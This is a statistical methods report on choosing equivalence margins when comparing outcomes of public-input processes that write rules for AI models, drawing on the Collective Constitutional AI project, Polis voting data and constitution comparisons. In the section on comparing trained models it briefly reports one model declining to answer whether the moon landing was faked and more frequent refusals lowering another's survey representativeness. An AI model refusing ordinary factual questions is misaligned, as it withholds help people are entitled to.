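# Choosing equivalence margins for comparing public-input results on AI behavior

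## What it means to call two public-input results the same

In a public-input process on AI behavior, a developer or research group asks people how an AI model should act and turns their answers into rules for the model. Participants usually judge options they are given, such as statements, draft principles or sample responses. This report calls the set of options the menu, and whoever or whatever wrote it (a research team, the participants themselves, a language model) the generator. The outcome of the process may be a share of people in favor, a ranking, a winning statement or a list of principles.

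Two runs of such a process will almost never give identical outcomes, even with the same menu, because different people take part. Anyone who claims that a result would have been the same with another menu therefore needs to state the largest difference between two outcomes that is still too small to matter. Statisticians call this the equivalence margin. Drug researchers have used such margins since the 1970s. Judging by published papers, nobody running a public-input exercise on AI has declared one before collecting data.

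### One process from start to finish

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked a sample of Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of written principles used to steer a model's training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in unusual detail, so the project is a good case for seeing where a menu enters the process.

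The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative spread of age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. They adapted seven from the constitution that Anthropic already used and wrote the rest to cover a range of views, including some they expected to be contentious, such as that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities.

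Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project alone screened the statements, using criteria fixed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that training on a constitution could not meet, and reworded some statements so that it could keep them. After screening, 275 statements remained, and the average participant voted on fewer than 40.

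The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. Polis's standard method sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. For each statement *s*, one estimates the probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with it, and multiplies these probabilities over all the groups:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

A statement that one group strongly supports and another rejects therefore scores low, however large the first group is. With two groups, the scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To decide how many statements to keep, the team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, a score that a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The team then merged near-duplicates, reworded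 every statement as an instruction ("Choose the response that…"), and trained a model on the resulting 75 principles.

The list of statements put to a vote changed over time. The research team wrote the first 21, participants added more, and moderators deleted some. The length of the developer's own document determined the cut-off. At 0.723, the cut-off was close to the median of 0.70, so a modest shift in votes can move a statement across it.

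### The claim about the seed statements

Huang and colleagues call the choice of seeds "an inherently subjective exercise". But they judge it "unlikely that these seed statements made a material difference in the final output", because there were 275 statements by the end and only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see the seeds. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's post about the project, repeats this judgment and acknowledges that the team could have chosen different examples. Nobody reran the process with different seeds, and neither text defines a material difference.

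The published details give some reason to doubt this judgment, though it may be right. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope, so seeds affect what people write, at least in form and subject. The modified platform also required each participant to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The earliest participants had only the 21 seeds to vote on, so they had to vote on every seed before they could add a statement.

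Nine of the 21 seeds appear, reworded or merged, in nine of the finished constitution's 75 principles. This is limited evidence that the seeds shaped the constitution, because the public submitted statements similar to several of the nine. For example, the researchers combined their seed against racist or sexist remarks with two similar public statements, so the principle would probably have existed without the seed. Others of the nine, such as the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, have no similar public statement among the duplicates the paper lists.

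Seed statements can affect the result even if they are excluded from the constitution. As examples of excluded "conflicting public statements", the paper gives one that puts the common good above individual preferences and one that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Both match, word for word, seeds that the researchers wrote. Statements that divide people drive the sorting into opinion groups, and every group-aware score depends on those groups. This pair of seeds could therefore have influenced which other statements were included, even though neither appears in the constitution.

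### What other Polis conversations suggest

Practitioners have long assumed that seeds influence a conversation. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes them as helping to set the tone and giving participants a starting point. The best large-scale data come from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which collected the voting records of 271 Polis conversations and analyzed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clean timeline. Organizers of these conversations wrote a median of 23 opening seeds, so the 21 in the Anthropic project were typical.

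Voters disagreed more often with the opening seeds (29.4% of votes) than with participants' statements (17.0%). A majority agreed with 70.1% of the seeds and with 84.2% of the participants' statements, counting only those with at least seven votes from people other than their author. On these figures, a set with a larger share of organizers' statements will tend to make the public look more divided.

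The study is observational, though, and Gelauff is cautious about what caused the gap. Organizers may write provocative seeds deliberately, as the Anthropic team partly did. Participants who have just voted on a run of agreeable statements may feel pressure to write another. Part of the gap may also come from the software. For most of the period since 2018, Polis has chosen which statement to show next with a formula that favors statements people agree with. With ten votes each and other things equal, a statement that everyone accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected. With thirty votes each, the ratio is 961. A participant's unpopular statement can become unlikely to be shown after a handful of votes, whereas early participants see unpopular seeds because there are few other statements yet.

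The formula matters for the argument that seed statements appear less often as the list of statements grows. A seed that the first voters liked would have kept a large advantage over one they didn't, and might have kept appearing for a long time. It is not clear from the published account whether the modified version Anthropic used kept the same formula.

Gelauff's findings on the opinion groups are more unsettling, because so many reports of Polis conversations lead with those groups. The platform can report between two and five groups. It recalculates them as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends on the order of events as well as on the final votes. When Gelauff applied the platform's own rules to the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.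 Gelauff says neither count is more correct, but the reported groups could not be recovered from the exported data in any meaningful way.

A statement's group-aware consensus score depends on the number of groups. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three, even though no one has changed a vote. Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so outsiders can at least check how much the published result depends on the grouping.

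This makes it worth testing whether other seeds would have produced a different constitution, though it doesn't show that they would have. Researchers could recruit two comparable samples, give each different seeds, and compare the outcomes. The harder part is deciding what result would count as "no material difference".

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the two outcomes, it is a mistake to conclude that the menu made no difference. The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result.

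An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains, unsurprising data could mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that there is one but the study was too small or too noisy to detect it. The test result alone doesn't show which of these is the case.

With public input the consequences are easy to see. Suppose 100 people judge a rule on one menu and 62% support it, while another 100 judge the same rule on a second menu and 50% do. A gap of 12 points could decide whether the rule has majority backing, yet it is not statistically significant at that sample size. An organizer who took non-significance for sameness would have found the menu harmless, and could have made that finding likelier still by recruiting fewer people. (Huang and colleagues use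 the word "equivalent" of the two models they trained, again with no margin stated.)

### The margin and the two tests

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption by presuming that the two outcomes differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. A study can show that any difference is smaller than a stated amount, though not that it is exactly zero.

The stated amount is called the margin. It is usually based on the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would matter for the decision. The idea goes back to 1954, when the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether two averages differ by more than the smallest amount of practical interest. In a public-input process, that amount might be the smallest shift in support that would lead a developer to adopt or drop a rule.

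The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Write *D* for the true difference in support between two menus and Δ for the margin. The procedure sets up two null hypotheses, the claims that the data must defeat:

- *D* ≤ −Δ: support is lower on the first menu by at least the margin.
- *D* ≥ Δ: support is higher on the first menu by at least the margin.

Each gets its own test. One takes the observed difference *d*, measures how far it lies from each end of the margin, and divides by the standard error SE, which expresses how much *d* would vary by chance from sample to sample:

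*z*₁ = (*d* + Δ) / SE  and  *z*₂ = (*d* − Δ) / SE

In large samples, at the 5% significance level, we reject the first hypothesis if *z*₁ is at least 1.645 and the second if *z*₂ is at most −1.645. We can declare the outcomes equivalent only if we reject both hypotheses.

The same decision can be made using a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The two results count as equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. Using 90% instead of the more familiar 95% does not relax the standard, because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail, and 90% remains in the middle. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because both have to succeed.

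### One result, two margins

Take two samples of 1,000 people. Each sample sees a different menu, and one rule appears on both. On the first menu 62% support the rule and on the second 59%. The observed difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points:

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 7.3 points. It contains zero, so the difference is not significant in an ordinary test. The 90% interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. If the margin is 5 points, equivalence fails because the upper end of the 90% interval exceeds the margin. The data are compatible with a difference of 6 points, which would matter by the organizer's own standard. If the margin is 7 points, the whole interval falls within it and the outcomes count as equivalent.

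The votes are identical in the two cases. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could have whichever answer they liked.

Neither figure is especially strict. *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States*, an opinion study that used the same procedure, treated associations of up to 2.5 percentage points as negligible. At this level of support, two samples of 1,000 could not meet that standard even if their results were identical, because sampling error alone would extend the 90% interval about 3.6 points on either side of zero. The calculation here accounts only for chance in who took part. Support also varies between menus produced by the same generator, and that variation needs to be measured separately.

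### Four verdicts

Lakens recommends reading the equivalence test alongside the ordinary difference test. Each test can be significant or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows one example of each outcome for a margin of 5 points.

| Support on the two menus | People per menu | 95% interval (points) | 90% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% and 61% | 1,000 | −3.3 to 5.3 | −2.6 to 4.6 | Equivalent |
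| 62% and 54% | 1,000 | 3.7 to 12.3 | 4.4 to 11.6 | Different |
| 62% and 59% | 10,000 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.9 to 4.1 | Different but too small to matter |
| 62% and 59% | 1,000 | −1.3 to 7.3 | −0.6 to 6.6 | Inconclusive |

The last two rows have the same percentages but different numbers of people. With 10,000 people per menu, the 3-point gap is both distinguishable from zero, since the 95% interval excludes zero, and below the margin, at the usual levels of confidence. The menu changed opinion, but not by enough to affect the decision. An ordinary significance test would have shown only that there was a difference, so very large exercises can raise alarm about differences too small to matter.

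People find "inconclusive" the hardest result to accept, because an observed gap of 3 points looks comfortably smaller than a margin of 5. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a similar example. Two groups of 15 people rate their mood, the averages differ by 0.32 of a scale point, and the margin is half a point. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the true difference could still be almost twice the margin. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval shrinks to between −0.50 and −0.14, just inside the margin. The way to resolve an inconclusive result is to collect more data, never to widen the margin.

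"Different" needs a qualification too, because two results can be called different without differing by more than the margin. In the second row of the table, the 95% interval starts at 3.7 points, so the true difference could still be under 5. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) point out in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* that people often mistake a significant difference combined with a failed equivalence test for proof that the difference is large enough to matter. Proving that requires the whole 95% interval to lie beyond the margin. Support of 62% and 50% with 1,000 people per menu would qualify, with an interval from 7.7 to 16.3 points. An organizer who means to throw out a result because the menu distorted it should want this stronger evidence. The weaker verdict is enough for an organizer who only needs to know whether the claim of sameness is unsupported.

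A report has to state the margin along with the verdict, whatever the verdict is. Lakens advises stating the range that the test ruled out instead of using summaries such as "no effect" or "similar results". For the 62% and 59% in the example, "equivalent at a margin of 7 points, inconclusive at 5" lets readers decide whether 7 points was a sensible amount to ignore, which they can't do if they are told only that "the two menus gave equivalent results".

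## Choosing the quantity on which the results are compared

In the examples so far, the margins of 5 and 7 points applied to support for a single rule that appeared on both menus. Most public-input processes produce something larger, such as a list of principles or a statement meant to represent a whole group's views. A 5-point margin can't be applied to a list until someone has defined what to count. That choice matters as much as the size of the margin, because two outcomes can be nearly identical by one measure and far apart by another.

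The table gives seven candidates. A and B are the outcomes from the first and second menus.

| Quantity | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a shared statement | support on A − support on B | percentage points |
| Group-aware consensus (GAC) of a shared statement | GAC on A − GAC on B | points on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Overlap of adopted principles | shared items ÷ all distinct items | share from 0 to 1 |
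| Agreement between rankings of *k* items | pairs in the same order ÷ *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | share of pairs |
| Identity of the winner | chance that A and B have the same winner | probability |
| Quality of the winner | quality of A's winner − quality of B's winner | depends on the definition of quality |
| Behavior of trained models | rate of a behavior under A − rate under B | percentage points of responses |

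### Support, overall and by group

Support for a shared statement is the easiest quantity to explain, and an organizer can compare it directly with the majority a rule requires. But it is available only for statements on both menus, and the voting software can distort it. Polis automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their real opinions of their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements the method could score. One automatic vote can move support for a statement with ten votes by 10 percentage points, though it hardly matters among 500 votes. An organizer with many shared statements could average the differences, but an average can hide churn, in which support rises for some statements and falls for others and the changes cancel out.

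Group-aware consensus gives smaller groups more protection, but its unit is harder to interpret. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 76% of the other scores 0.72, the same as one supported by 85% of each. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, so a margin of 0.05 does not mean the same with five groups as with two. Two menus can also divide the same public into different groups.

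Taking the geometric mean solves part of the problem. With two groups this is the square root of the product, with five groups the fifth root, and 85% support everywhere then scores 0.85 regardless of the number of groups. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, take another route and use the lowest approval in any group:

min over *g* of P(agree | *g*, *s*)

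This gives a result in percentage points. The groups also don't depend on the menu, because participants placed themselves on a five-step political scale from very liberal to very conservative. An organizer could therefore score both menus over the same groups. However, organizers have to collect sensitive information, and the score depends on one group, which may be small. With 300 participants in five equal groups, each group's share has a standard error of around 5 points.

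### Why lists jump at a cut-off

If 86% of one group and 85% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731, which is above the Anthropic project's cut-off of 0.723, so it enters the constitution. If support is one point lower in each group, the score is 0.85 × 0.84 = 0.714 and the statement is left out.

Chance can easily produce a larger difference than the gap between 0.731 and 0.714. The project collected at most 139 votes per statement on average, or about 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. An 85% share estimated from 70 votes has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the product of two such shares has a standard error of about 0.05, three times that gap. Even a repeat run with the same menu would probably move a number of statements across the cutoff. Because the list was fixed at 95 ideas, each new idea would also push another one out.

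The usual measure of overlap, shared ideas divided by distinct ideas, makes these exchanges look large. Two lists of 95 ideas that share 80 contain 110 distinct ideas, so their overlap is 80/110, or 0.73. Only 15 ideas on each list (16%) lack a counterpart, but each exchange leaves one unmatched idea on each list, and the measure counts both. For lists of this length, an overlap of 0.90 requires 90 shared ideas, and an overlap of about 0.50 requires 63.

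People also report overlap without saying how they calculated it. Huang and colleagues reported "roughly 50% overlap in concepts" between the public constitution and Anthropic's own, but did not say what they divided by. If half the ideas on each list had a counterpart on the other, the formula in the table would give an overlap of only 0.33.

Another decision is whether to count the ideas that both processes rejected. Hafid and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured how alike two opinions were by comparing who had approved them. They chose the Hamming distance, the share of all entries that differ, because a zero in their data meant disapproval, and a person disapproving of both opinions was evidence that the opinions were alike. The Jaccard index, the overlap formula used here, leaves out shared zeros, which in this case are the ideas both processes rejected.

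The choice of quantity makes a big difference for lists of principles. If the two lists of 95 came from a common pool of 275 ideas, they would differ on 30 ideas and match on the other 245, or 89% of the pool. The same two lists would therefore score 0.73 on overlap of adopted principles and 0.89 on agreement across the pool. Adding 200 ideas that nobody likes to the pool would raise the second score to 0.94 without changing either list. Overlap is the safer choice for a declared margin because an organizer can't raise it by adding unpopular ideas.

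A less erratic method is to compare the scores themselves and count a statement as changed only if its score is well above the cut-off on one menu and well below it on the other. This requires a second number, the minimum distance from the cut-off, for which the standard error of 0.05 is a starting point.

### Rankings and winners

A ranking keeps information that a cut-off throws away. Twenty shared statements form 190 pairs, and agreement can be measured as the share of pairs that both menus put in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half. The measure's weakness is that it counts every pair equally. If the first menu's winner comes last on the second menu and the other statements keep their order, 171 of the 190 pairs still agree, so a margin that accepted 90% agreement would pass this result. Swapping only the top two statements also changes the winner, but leaves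 99.5% of pairs in agreement.

A developer who will use only the winning statement may want to know whether both menus produced the same one. The result of a single comparison is either yes or no, so there is nothing to set a margin on. The organizer would have to run the process many times to estimate how often the two menus agree, and compare that with how often two runs of the same menu agree. When two leading statements have exactly equal support in the population, two runs will pick the same winner only half the time, however many people take part.

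First place on a leaderboard of AI models can depend on very few votes. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models, and a statistical model turns their votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the order. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to replace the top model. This is a worst case, because the method selects the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would usually change nothing. Rankings were easier to change where scores were closer together. Public-input processes on AI can also have close scores at the top, especially when most participants agree with most statements.

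Repeat runs may not reveal this fragility if language models do the deliberating. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) examined committees of AI models in a setting where exact reruns gave identical results, and found that slight changes to the prompt still often reversed the committee's recommendation. A process can therefore give the same winner in every exact rerun but a different one when someone rewords the menu.

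### Comparing how good the winners are

Two different winners may be equally good. If 71% of a new sample support the first menu's winner and 70% support the second's, a developer may not mind that the texts differ. Quality varies by degree, so it can have a margin, but someone has to define it first. One definition is the share of people who support the winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) offers another definition, critical epsilon, for statements meant to express common ground.

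They start from the principle that a group of voters should have veto power in proportion to its size. Suppose there is a large pool of possible statements. A coalition of 30% of voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, and that set makes up more than 70% of the pool. A coalition of 60% needs to agree on only a little over 40% of the pool. Critical epsilon is the amount by which one must raise these requirements before no coalition can block the statement. An equivalent way to write it for a statement *a* is:

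ε(*a*) = the largest value of |*T*|/*n* + μ(*S*) − 1, or 0 if that value is negative

Here *T* is a coalition among *n* voters, *S* is a set of statements that every member of *T* prefers to *a*, and μ(*S*) is *S*'s share of the pool. If 40% of voters all prefer the same 80% of the pool to *a*, the value is 0.40 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.20. Lower values are better, and zero means no coalition has grounds for a veto.

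Chooi and colleagues tested the measure on simulated voters. For each experiment, they took 100 descriptions of fictional adults and had a language model write one statement on behalf of each. The model then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each method of choosing a winner was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, except for one generator, which was given only the topic. The researchers scored each result against the full set of 100 voters and 100 statements. They did this for six political topics and for mixed, conservative and progressive populations. The table gives average scores for the topic of abortion.

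| Method | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Generator also given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random statement from outside the pool | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |
| Voting rule based on vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |

If an organizer had set a margin of 0.02 for the difference between the topic-only generator and the veto rule, the two methods would, on these averages alone, count as about equally good for the mixed population, where they differ by 0.0095, and for progressives, where they differ by 0.0185. For conservatives the difference is 0.2762, almost 14 times the margin, and the generator did worse than a random statement. Equivalence in a mixed sample therefore may not hold for a large group within the public, so an organizer who wants to claim it for such groups has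 to test them separately.

The population effect also depends on the topic. On healthcare, the topic-only generator scored slightly better with conservatives (0.0050) than with the mixed population (0.0080). The pool of statements also changed along with the voters, because each simulated person contributed one. And the voters are a language model's impressions of conservatives and progressives, so the figures can show that equivalence may depend on the population, but not how much it would among real people.

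The measure also leaves little room for methods to differ, because many scores in the mixed population are close to zero. On healthcare, even a statement picked at random from the pool averaged 0.0082, against 0.0003 for the veto rule. With a margin of 0.02, random choice would count as equivalent to the best method. Before adopting a quantity, it is worth checking that it can distinguish a good outcome from an arbitrary one.

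Scores are also meaningful only relative to a pool, since the same statement can do well against extreme alternatives and badly against moderate ones. Comparing winners from two menus therefore requires scoring both against a common pool, as Chooi and colleagues did when they measured newly generated statements against the original 100.

### When the menus contain different texts

Much of the arithmetic so far assumed that the same statements appeared on both menus. If different generators wrote the menus, they may share no statements. One menu might include "The AI should be honest" and the other "The AI should admit when it is unsure", and a 6-point difference in support between these statements could come from the wording, the content or the rest of the menu.

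One remedy is to put a small set of identical statements on both menus, just as exam boards repeat some questions across two versions of a test. The difference in support for these anchor items shows how far the surrounding menu shifts opinion. This difference has a simple unit, and the standard tests apply to it directly. But anchor items do not measure support for the statements that differ, which may supply most of the adopted principles, and adding many anchors makes the two menus more alike.

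Organizers also need to show the anchors to every participant. In the long, open-ended Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, the median participant voted on about 15% of the available statements, compared with 93% in conversations with short lists. If the software chooses which statements people see, the participants who judge an anchor on one menu may differ from those who judge it on the other.

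Researchers can compare lists that have no sentences in common by coding the texts into ideas. Huang and colleagues had two people independently break statements into distinct ideas and settle disagreements by discussion. To compare the two constitutions, the researchers also labeled each principle with one or two words and looked for matches. In one of the borderline cases, they decided that the public's principle against sexual harassment overlapped with an Anthropic principle that included harassment in a list of things to avoid.

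Broad labels such as "safety" will produce more overlap than narrow ones, so a margin on coded ideas is incomplete without the coding rules. Automatic coding also depends on such choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used software to merge similar principles but still had to choose the similarity threshold, which was 0.42 in one step and a stricter 0.3 in another. With human coders, it helps if they don't know which menu a text came from, and if the organizer reports the overlap under both a strict and a generous definition of a match.

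### Asking new participants to judge both outcomes

A third approach is to leave the texts as they are and ask people who took part in neither process to compare them. Bell and colleagues did this with two constitutions of ten principles each. The first came from Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model infers principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. The second came from the researchers' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, which drew half the principles from the reasons people gave for such choices and half from survey answers about how AI should behave in general.

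The researchers recruited 101 people and randomly assigned them to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people saw both constitutions in full. For their own use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 the other. For governing AI across the US population, 40 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 the other, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 favored the grounded constitution and 2 the other, with six ties.

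The other 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the lists they came from, and the large preference disappeared. On a five-point scale for personal agreement, principles from the grounded constitution averaged 4.44 and those from its rival 4.57, a difference of −0.13 with an interval from about −0.31 to 0.04. The averages slightly favored the rival on every question, including whether a principle would suit the general population. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference on six of seven further criteria, although their published intervals exclude zero for two, fairness and faithfulness (whether a principle resists distortion).

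Someone who compared the constitutions principle by principle, with a margin of half a point on the agreement scale, would have declared them equivalent, even though four in five people who saw them in full preferred the same one.

A possible reason is that all ten principles in the rival constitution concern the style and completeness of answers, such as clear structure and detail, and few people would object to any of them. The constitution contains nothing about false information or bias, which people can notice only if they read the full list. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for their choice between constitutions, but the principle about it ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles one at a time.

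The survey format may explain some of the contrast, since one group had to choose between two documents while the other gave separate ratings that were mostly near the top of the scale. The two constitutions also drew on different data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of who or what wrote them. The study still gives a good reason not to infer that whole lists are equivalent just because their items are.

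When participants compare two constitutions directly, an even split doesn't show that the constitutions are alike, because half of them may strongly prefer one and half the other. Organizers can reduce the risk of misreading a split by also asking participants how much the difference matters to them, or whether they would accept either constitution.

People comparing two lists of selected opinions can also look at what each list leaves out. Hafid and colleagues calculate the share of participants who approve of none of the selected opinions. This measure works even when the two lists have no text in common. Their coverage gap measures how far the most neglected opinion is from the nearest selected one, based on how differently people voted on the two. None of the selection methods they compared did best on every criterion, so two lists could easily be equivalent on one criterion and differ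 on another. The share of participants left out also barely distinguishes lists on questions where people mostly agree. On the questions that Hafid and colleagues class as consensual, even five opinions chosen at random leave less than 5% of people without one they approve of.

### Comparing what the models do

The remaining approach is to train a model on each outcome and give both models the same prompts. This comes closest to what users will experience, and it works even if the constitutions share no wording, but the result depends heavily on the prompts.

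Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and random seeds. The models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These differences would fall within almost any reasonable margin. But the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, which the researchers attribute to more frequent refusals. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

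Bell and colleagues found a similar pattern with two much smaller models trained on their constitutions. Scores on MMLU differed by only 0.33 percentage points. The researchers also gave each model 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and classified the responses. The model trained on the grounded constitution tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model. It made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, while the other model did so in 37%.

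Knowledge tests are a poor choice because the constitutions were not meant to change what the models know. Prompts that probe the disputed principles are more informative, but they can exaggerate the difference if researchers write them to make the models disagree, as Huang and colleagues did for part of their comparison. A fair set would include both ordinary and sensitive requests, with separate results for each kind. Both studies trained only one model per constitution, so it is hard to know how much of a difference in behavior would have appeared between two training runs on the same constitution.

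The right quantity depends on the claim. If the claim is about whether other seed statements would have changed Anthropic's public constitution, new participants should compare the whole constitutions, and researchers should compare the models trained on them using the same prompts. Anchor items are much cheaper and can help explain a difference, but they can't establish that the constitutions are equivalent. An organizer who uses several quantities needs a margin for each in its own unit, and should claim overall equivalence only if the results meet every margin.

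## Deriving the number for the margin

The margins of 5 and 7 points in the earlier examples were only illustrations. An organizer who wants to make a real claim needs a reason for the number. Researchers in medicine, psychology and AI have used six kinds of reason: the decision at stake, the judgment of the people affected, the variation between repeat runs, a share of a known effect, convention, and what the budget allows. Since no public-input exercise on AI has declared a margin, the public-input examples below are hypothetical unless they name a study.

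### The decision at stake

The most direct way to set a margin is to work out how far a result would have to move before somebody acted differently. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example from health economics. People will pay about $40 to $50 to avoid a day of eye irritation. If a program that stops people touching their eyes costs $20 a year, it has to prevent at least half a day of irritation a year to be worth the money, and its funders can ignore any smaller effect.

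The organizer writes down the criterion for adopting a rule, estimates support for each draft rule from a pilot, and calculates which decisions would change if support rose or fell by one point, two points and so on. Suppose a developer adopts every rule that at least 60% of people support, and ten draft rules got 88, 84, 79, 75, 71, 68, 65, 57, 52 and 41% in the pilot. A rise of 3 points would bring in the rule at 57%, so the margin is 3 points. If the developer intends to review that rule separately whatever happens, the next decision to change would be on the rule at 65%, which would be dropped if support fell by more than 5 points, so the margin can be 5 points.

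If the outcome is the behavior of a trained model, the organizer can count the responses affected. Suppose a model answers a million political questions a month, and the developer would rewrite a rule if it added an unwanted disclaimer to 20,000 of the answers. The margin is then 2 percentage points of responses.

An advantage of this kind of margin is that a critic can dispute the 60% requirement or the figure of 20,000, and everyone can see how the margin would change.

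The method works badly when many items lie close to a cut-off. In Anthropic's constitution project, the cut-off was 0.723 and the median score was 0.70, so a margin strict enough to keep every statement on the same side of the cut-off would be close to zero, and no affordable study could meet it. The organizer would have to accept a certain number of changed statements or compare the model's behavior instead of the list, and would need to justify either choice.

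Pilot figures are also uncertain. If 57% of a sample of 200 people support a rule, the standard error is 3.5 points, so true support may already be above 60%. Some developers also have no fixed criterion for adopting rules. If staff can adopt or drop a rule for reasons other than its support, no particular shift in support is certain to change their decision.

### What people notice or mind

Medical researchers have long asked how much a score on a questionnaire must change before the change means something to a patient. One answer is the anchor-based method, which compares the scores with a simple question that people can answer directly. In one version clinicians judge whether each patient has improved, and in another the patients judge for themselves. Anvari and Lakens (2021), in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, adapt the method for psychology:

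1. Measure the outcome, such as mood, at two points in time.
2. At the second point, also ask people whether they feel much less positive, a little less, the same, a little more or much more. This question is the anchor.
3. Calculate each person's change in score.
4. Average the changes among people who answered "a little".

On a common 20-item mood questionnaire with a five-point scale, scores changed by an average of 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones among people who said their mood had changed a little. This suggests a smallest effect size of interest of about 0.3. Some people will have noticed changes smaller than the average, so a cautious margin would be lower.

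Anvari and Lakens recommend the method for things that people experience. It doesn't suit support shares, because no participant experiences the difference between 62% and 59%. But participants can compare two lists of principles or two model responses. Suppose an organizer shows people pairs of 20-principle lists in which one, two, four or eight principles differ, and asks whether the difference matters to them. If most people mind four replacements but not two, the organizer could require two lists to share at least 18 principles, which is an overlap of 0.82 (18 of 22 distinct principles).

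The closest thing to anchor data on public input is OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank chatbot responses to value-sensitive prompts, and to rate and write criteria for a good response. For example, one criterion for a response about universal basic income was to present thorough pros and cons. The shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four criteria per prompt, and a response's score is the share it meets.

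In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the pairwise comparisons. When two scores were close, the higher one predicted people's preference only slightly better than chance, and larger gaps predicted it more reliably. Hitzig and colleagues describe this relationship with a logistic regression, which has the general form:

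ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *gap*

*P* is the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. To get a margin, an organizer would choose the value of *P* below which a comparison counts as a near-tie, here called *P*\*, and solve for the gap:

margin = (ln(*P*\* / (1 − *P*\*)) − *a*) / *b*

The appendix plots the estimates as odds ratios and gives one standard deviation as 0.17 for the short rubrics and 0.19 for the full ones. This example uses an invented odds ratio of 1.3 per standard deviation of 0.17 and assumes that people are evenly split when the scores are equal, so *a* is zero. The margin is then 0.13 if anything under 55% counts as a near-tie, or 0.26 if the limit is 60%. Meeting one more criterion out of four raises a score by 0.25, so the stricter limit allows an average difference of about half a criterion per prompt, and the looser one about a whole criterion.

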